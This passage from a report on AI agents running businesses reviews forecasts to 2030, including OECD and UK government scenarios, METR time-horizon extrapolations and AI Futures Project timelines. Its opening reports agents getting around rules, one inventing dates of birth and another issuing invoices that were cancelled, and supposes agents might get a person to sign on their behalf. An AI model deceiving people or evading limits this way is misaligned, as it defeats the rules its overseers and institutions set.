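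A more capable agent might also choose work that needs no licence, or persuade a person to sign on its behalf. Some agents already evade limits in cruder ways, as Gemini did by inventing dates of birth and Qwen did with its invoices, which Bottleneck Labs cancelled. These cases show that agents will try to get around a rule, but they give little reason to think agents could defeat a bank or regulator determined to stop them.

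Better AI can't remove all the delay, even where everyone cooperates, because someone still has to observe enough rides or prescriptions to find the rare errors. A larger fleet does gather that evidence faster. Institutions are therefore likely to matter most in medicine, transport and finance, and least in software and in research inside AI companies.

They explain little about the losses in Andon Labs' contest, where even businesses that were allowed to trade and advertise attracted very few buyers.

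## Forecasts to 2030

None of the main forecasts gives a date by which an agent will run a profitable shop. Forecasters usually predict things that are easier to measure, such as the length of software tasks AI can finish, or when AI will take over AI research. The relevance of these predictions to running a shop depends on how well skill in software carries over to work with slow feedback and unpredictable customers.

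### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible futures for the most advanced AI. The paper, written for the OECD, draws on published research and interviews with nine experts. The last column below gives the best agent's 50% time horizon on software tasks.

| Scenario | What agents do unaided in 2030 | What is still missing | Software task |
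|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Short, clearly defined tasks, some of which would take a person hours | Learning new skills, solving novel problems, staying coherent on long tasks | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Well-defined computer tasks worth hours or days, and simple dealings with people | Learning after release, physical work outside controlled places; people still review important decisions | 2 days |
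| Progress continues | Digital projects worth about a month, within limits that people set | Fully flexible learning, and equal skill in complex physical and social settings | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Almost all professional work on computers, including setting and revising strategy | Physical skill: robots still lag people in most roles | Over a month |

The task lengths start from METR's measurements in 2025, when horizons were doubling about every seven months. Under "Progress stalls", the horizon doubles once more and stops. Under "Progress continues", it keeps doubling at the same pace. Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last if progress slows, and 10% less time if it accelerates.

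The days in the table appear to be 24 hours long. Doubling GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes eight times gives about 580 hours, which is 24 full days, or more than 14 working weeks.

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and AI soon passed some of their figures for 2030. In December 2025, two months before the paper came out, METR measured a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, longer than the "Progress stalls" scenario allows for 2030. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours was close to the 48 hours in "Progress slows". AI therefore did not stall in 2025, though they point out that a plateau could begin later, for instance in 2027.

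The agents of late 2026 fit "Progress slows" in other ways too. They do a lot of well-defined computer work, but people still have to define it and check the results. "Progress continues" describes agents that pursue an objective with little supervision and learn on the job to some extent. So far, agents running shops have done neither well. "Progress accelerates" is further off, since it requires AI to match people at most or all cognitive work. In November, Hong found that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

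The nine experts mostly expected something between "Progress slows" and "Progress continues", but had little confidence in their predictions. They thought AI would improve more slowly at open-ended, highly social tasks, where errors compound and an agent has to learn as it goes. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a variant called "Forgetful AI", in which systems become much more creative and better at monitoring their own work but still can't retain what they learn after training. For example, such an agent could write an excellent business plan but keep making the same ordering mistake.

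### Extending the trend to a year's work

METR's time horizons allow a more precise forecast, though not necessarily a more reliable one. The time until agents reach a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The current horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a year-long task is 50 times as long, which is 5.64 doublings (log₂ 50). The horizon would reach a year in 20 months, in mid-2028, if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in 39 months, in early 2030, if it doubles every seven.

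If the true starting horizon were 17 hours or 92 hours, the mid-2028 date would move by only about four months. The date depends far more on the doubling time, which has changed before. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days (3.6 months).

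The pace could slow again because some of the recent gains came from spending much more on reinforcement learning. Companies could increase that spending quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that this would slow the trend in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no slowdown yet.

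The total amount of computing may not limit progress before 2030. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that companies could train a model with 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4 by 2030. The estimate assumes that investors will keep paying for ever larger training runs.

The next table extends the 40-hour horizon forward at four possible paces. In the first and last rows, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and later doubling times change at the rates Hobbs and colleagues used. The right-hand column assumes that agents' horizons on real work stay 33 times shorter, the ratio Naam estimated for work inside OpenAI.

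| Pace | Year-long benchmark task | Year-long task in real work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |
| Every 3.6 months | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Every 7 months | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Spring 2030 | 2042 |

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it adds 18 months at the current pace and 35 months at the slower constant pace. Naam's ratio compares horizons at an 80% success rate. At 50%, the ratio was nearer 20, which would add 16 months at the current pace.

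A growing shortfall would cause much longer delays. METR's horizon now doubles 3.3 times a year. If the shortfall doubled once a year, it would cancel one of those doublings, and AI would not be able to do year-long tasks in real work until mid-2031. If METR's horizon doubled only every seven months, the same growth in the shortfall would delay this until late 2041.

These dates depend on several assumptions that could fail:

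- **Longer tasks keep getting harder at the same rate.** Fithian found that this held reasonably well for tasks longer than half an hour, but that is weak evidence about tasks of 2,000 hours.
- **A year's work is one long task.** Employees learn a great deal about their customers and colleagues in a year, which METR's self-contained tasks don't require.
- **A 50% success rate is enough.** An employer who wants 80% would have to wait for another 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the current pace, if METR's curve keeps its present shape.
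- **Other work follows software.** Naam's ratio comes from AI research, which also takes place on computers. The shortfall for running a shop could be much larger.

### Could AI speed up its own development?

The first row of the table describes what might happen if AI made AI research faster. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, because 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36. The horizon would then become infinite in late 2029. No real trend would follow the formula that far, but a small change in the assumed acceleration can move a forecast by years.

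The AI Futures Project had this problem when it used time horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers.

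Their simplest model uses three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

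The result is sensitive to the first number. METR's study of programmers found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI especially useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by about a year. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, estimated in April that AI made them four times as fast.

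The three forecasters combined this model with other evidence and their own judgement. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they can, were far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
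| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In November, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

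Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of AI having such a large effect by November.

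Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies for Anthropic's researchers. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. Under a simple model that gives the two equal importance, effective labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

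Cotra writes that if that effect kept compounding, a simple extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a thousand AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for the same processors. A twofold speed-up shows that this bottleneck hasn't stopped progress so far, but it could become serious later.

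The evidence is also difficult to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published their update quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

The report on Anthropic is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence that AI will soon do all white-collar work. An AI researcher can run an experiment and see the result the same day, without needing a licence or a customer. Better AI researchers might invent methods that let agents learn from much less experience, which could help a shop too. But someone would still have to try those methods in shops, where results take weeks. The forecast that AI will do all white-collar work before 2028 leaves very little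 time for such trials.

### Similar abilities, different outcomes

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) appeared in June and contains no scenario in which AI stops improving. Its five scenarios cover three levels of ability:

| AI's ability in 2030 | Scenario with less disruption | Scenario with more disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn: few organisations use AI widely | Open Frontier: many do, and job losses are considerable |
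| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth: people stay involved in most tasks | Transformation Economy: AI does most tasks without them |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | – | Take-Off: companies race ahead and neglect safety |

In the first two rows, AI is equally capable but the results differ, because people choose differently how much to use it and how far to trust it. So even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to predict how many shops agents will run in 2030. The office expects some barriers to adoption in every scenario. It gives no probabilities and leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against the scenarios.

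*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, and *AI as Normal Technology* differ strongly about the long term, but writers from both sides published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). It predicts that AI will reach the top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028. Until at least the end of 2029, however, it expects AI to keep failing at routine real-world tasks, because unusual situations will still cause errors, and to be unsuitable where failure is unacceptable. The statement nevertheless suggests that AI's economic effect could match that of the internet.

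The results of 2026 fit this picture well so far. GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on ARC-AGI-3, while agents running shops still mishandled simple requests. But the prediction assumes a world without strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less anything people can. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a substantial chance that such AI will arrive before 2028. If it did, failures in 2029 might be rare.

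### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output. *AI 2027*, published in April, predicted that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 but would often be unreliable in practice.

These predictions were roughly right about programming and wrong about most other work. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, reported that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. In October, even the best agent failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Companies could use such agents as programming tools but could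 rarely replace an employee with one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, marked their own scenario. They concluded in February that the numbers had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. With more data, the group revised the pace to between 70% and 90% in August. Forecasters who grade themselves can be generous, especially about predictions without numbers, but several of the predictions were precise enough for anyone to check:

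| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| ryan_greenblatt: an eight-hour time horizon is possible by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes; a model passed eight hours in February 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

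The forecasts for 2025 mostly overestimated progress, and Cotra's for 2026 underestimated it. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* now looks too slow as well. It predicted that agents would handle month-long software tasks (167 hours) by the end of 2027 if their time horizons kept doubling every four months. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, agents would reach that length by mid-2027 at the most recent pace.

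Forecasters have also changed their minds often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after new models did better than expected. By August the date was November 2027. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a date that moves by two years in eight months could easily move again, in either direction.

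Revenue and test scores were easier to predict than what agents would do in ordinary jobs. Naam compares the horizons in *AI 2027* with agents' results on real work inside OpenAI and finds that the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long. The comparison has the same weaknesses as Naam's other ratios, but those weaknesses don't easily explain so large a gap.

### Results to watch for before 2030

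METR's horizon will be the earliest test of the trend. It would reach about 490 hours at the end of 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, but only about 145 hours if it doubles every seven months. Measurement errors could obscure that difference, but by the end of 2028 the two forecasts would differ by a factor of ten, at about 4,900 and 480 hours. METR may need another measure before then, since few people can spend months on a test task to show how long it takes.

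OpenAI could show whether the shortfall on real work is growing by repeating its measurement on the same mix of internal tasks. In autumn 2026, its agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on these tasks. If the shortfall stays constant and METR's trend continues, that figure should reach about two hours by autumn 2027. If it is under half an hour then, the shortfall will have grown at least fourfold.

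The AI Futures Project's prediction of a Superhuman AI Researcher could prove wrong by the end of 2027. If leading AI companies are still competing to hire human researchers for their ideas in 2028, the project was too optimistic about the technology. The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it cannot be scored if one occurs. Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic published the evidence it removed from METR's report.

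To test models on ordinary office work, Epoch could give new ones the same 11 tasks it used in October 2026, including any that agents have since mastered. If a model met every requirement on all 11 several times in a row, that would be strong evidence for "Progress continues" or something faster. The evidence would be even stronger if other employers got the same result with their own work.

The joint statement's forecast should be tested on routine errands, such as booking a trip, returning a faulty product or moving an appointment. If an agent completed 999 out of 1,000 such errands on live websites before the end of 2029, without breaking its instructions, the forecast would have been too pessimistic. A success rate of 95% would still support it, because someone who gave the agent one errand a day would see it fail more than once a month on average.

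Business is the hardest area to test, since luck can ruin a good shop or rescue a bad one. Andon Labs or a competitor could give agents and human founders 50 businesses each, with equal budgets, and compare their profits after a year, deducting the cost of running the models and of any human help. If the agents' average profit matched the founders', that would be strong evidence that agents can cope with an open-ended environment. If agents still trailed badly in 2029 and METR's time horizon for software tasks had passed a year, skill at those tasks would be a poor guide to running a business.
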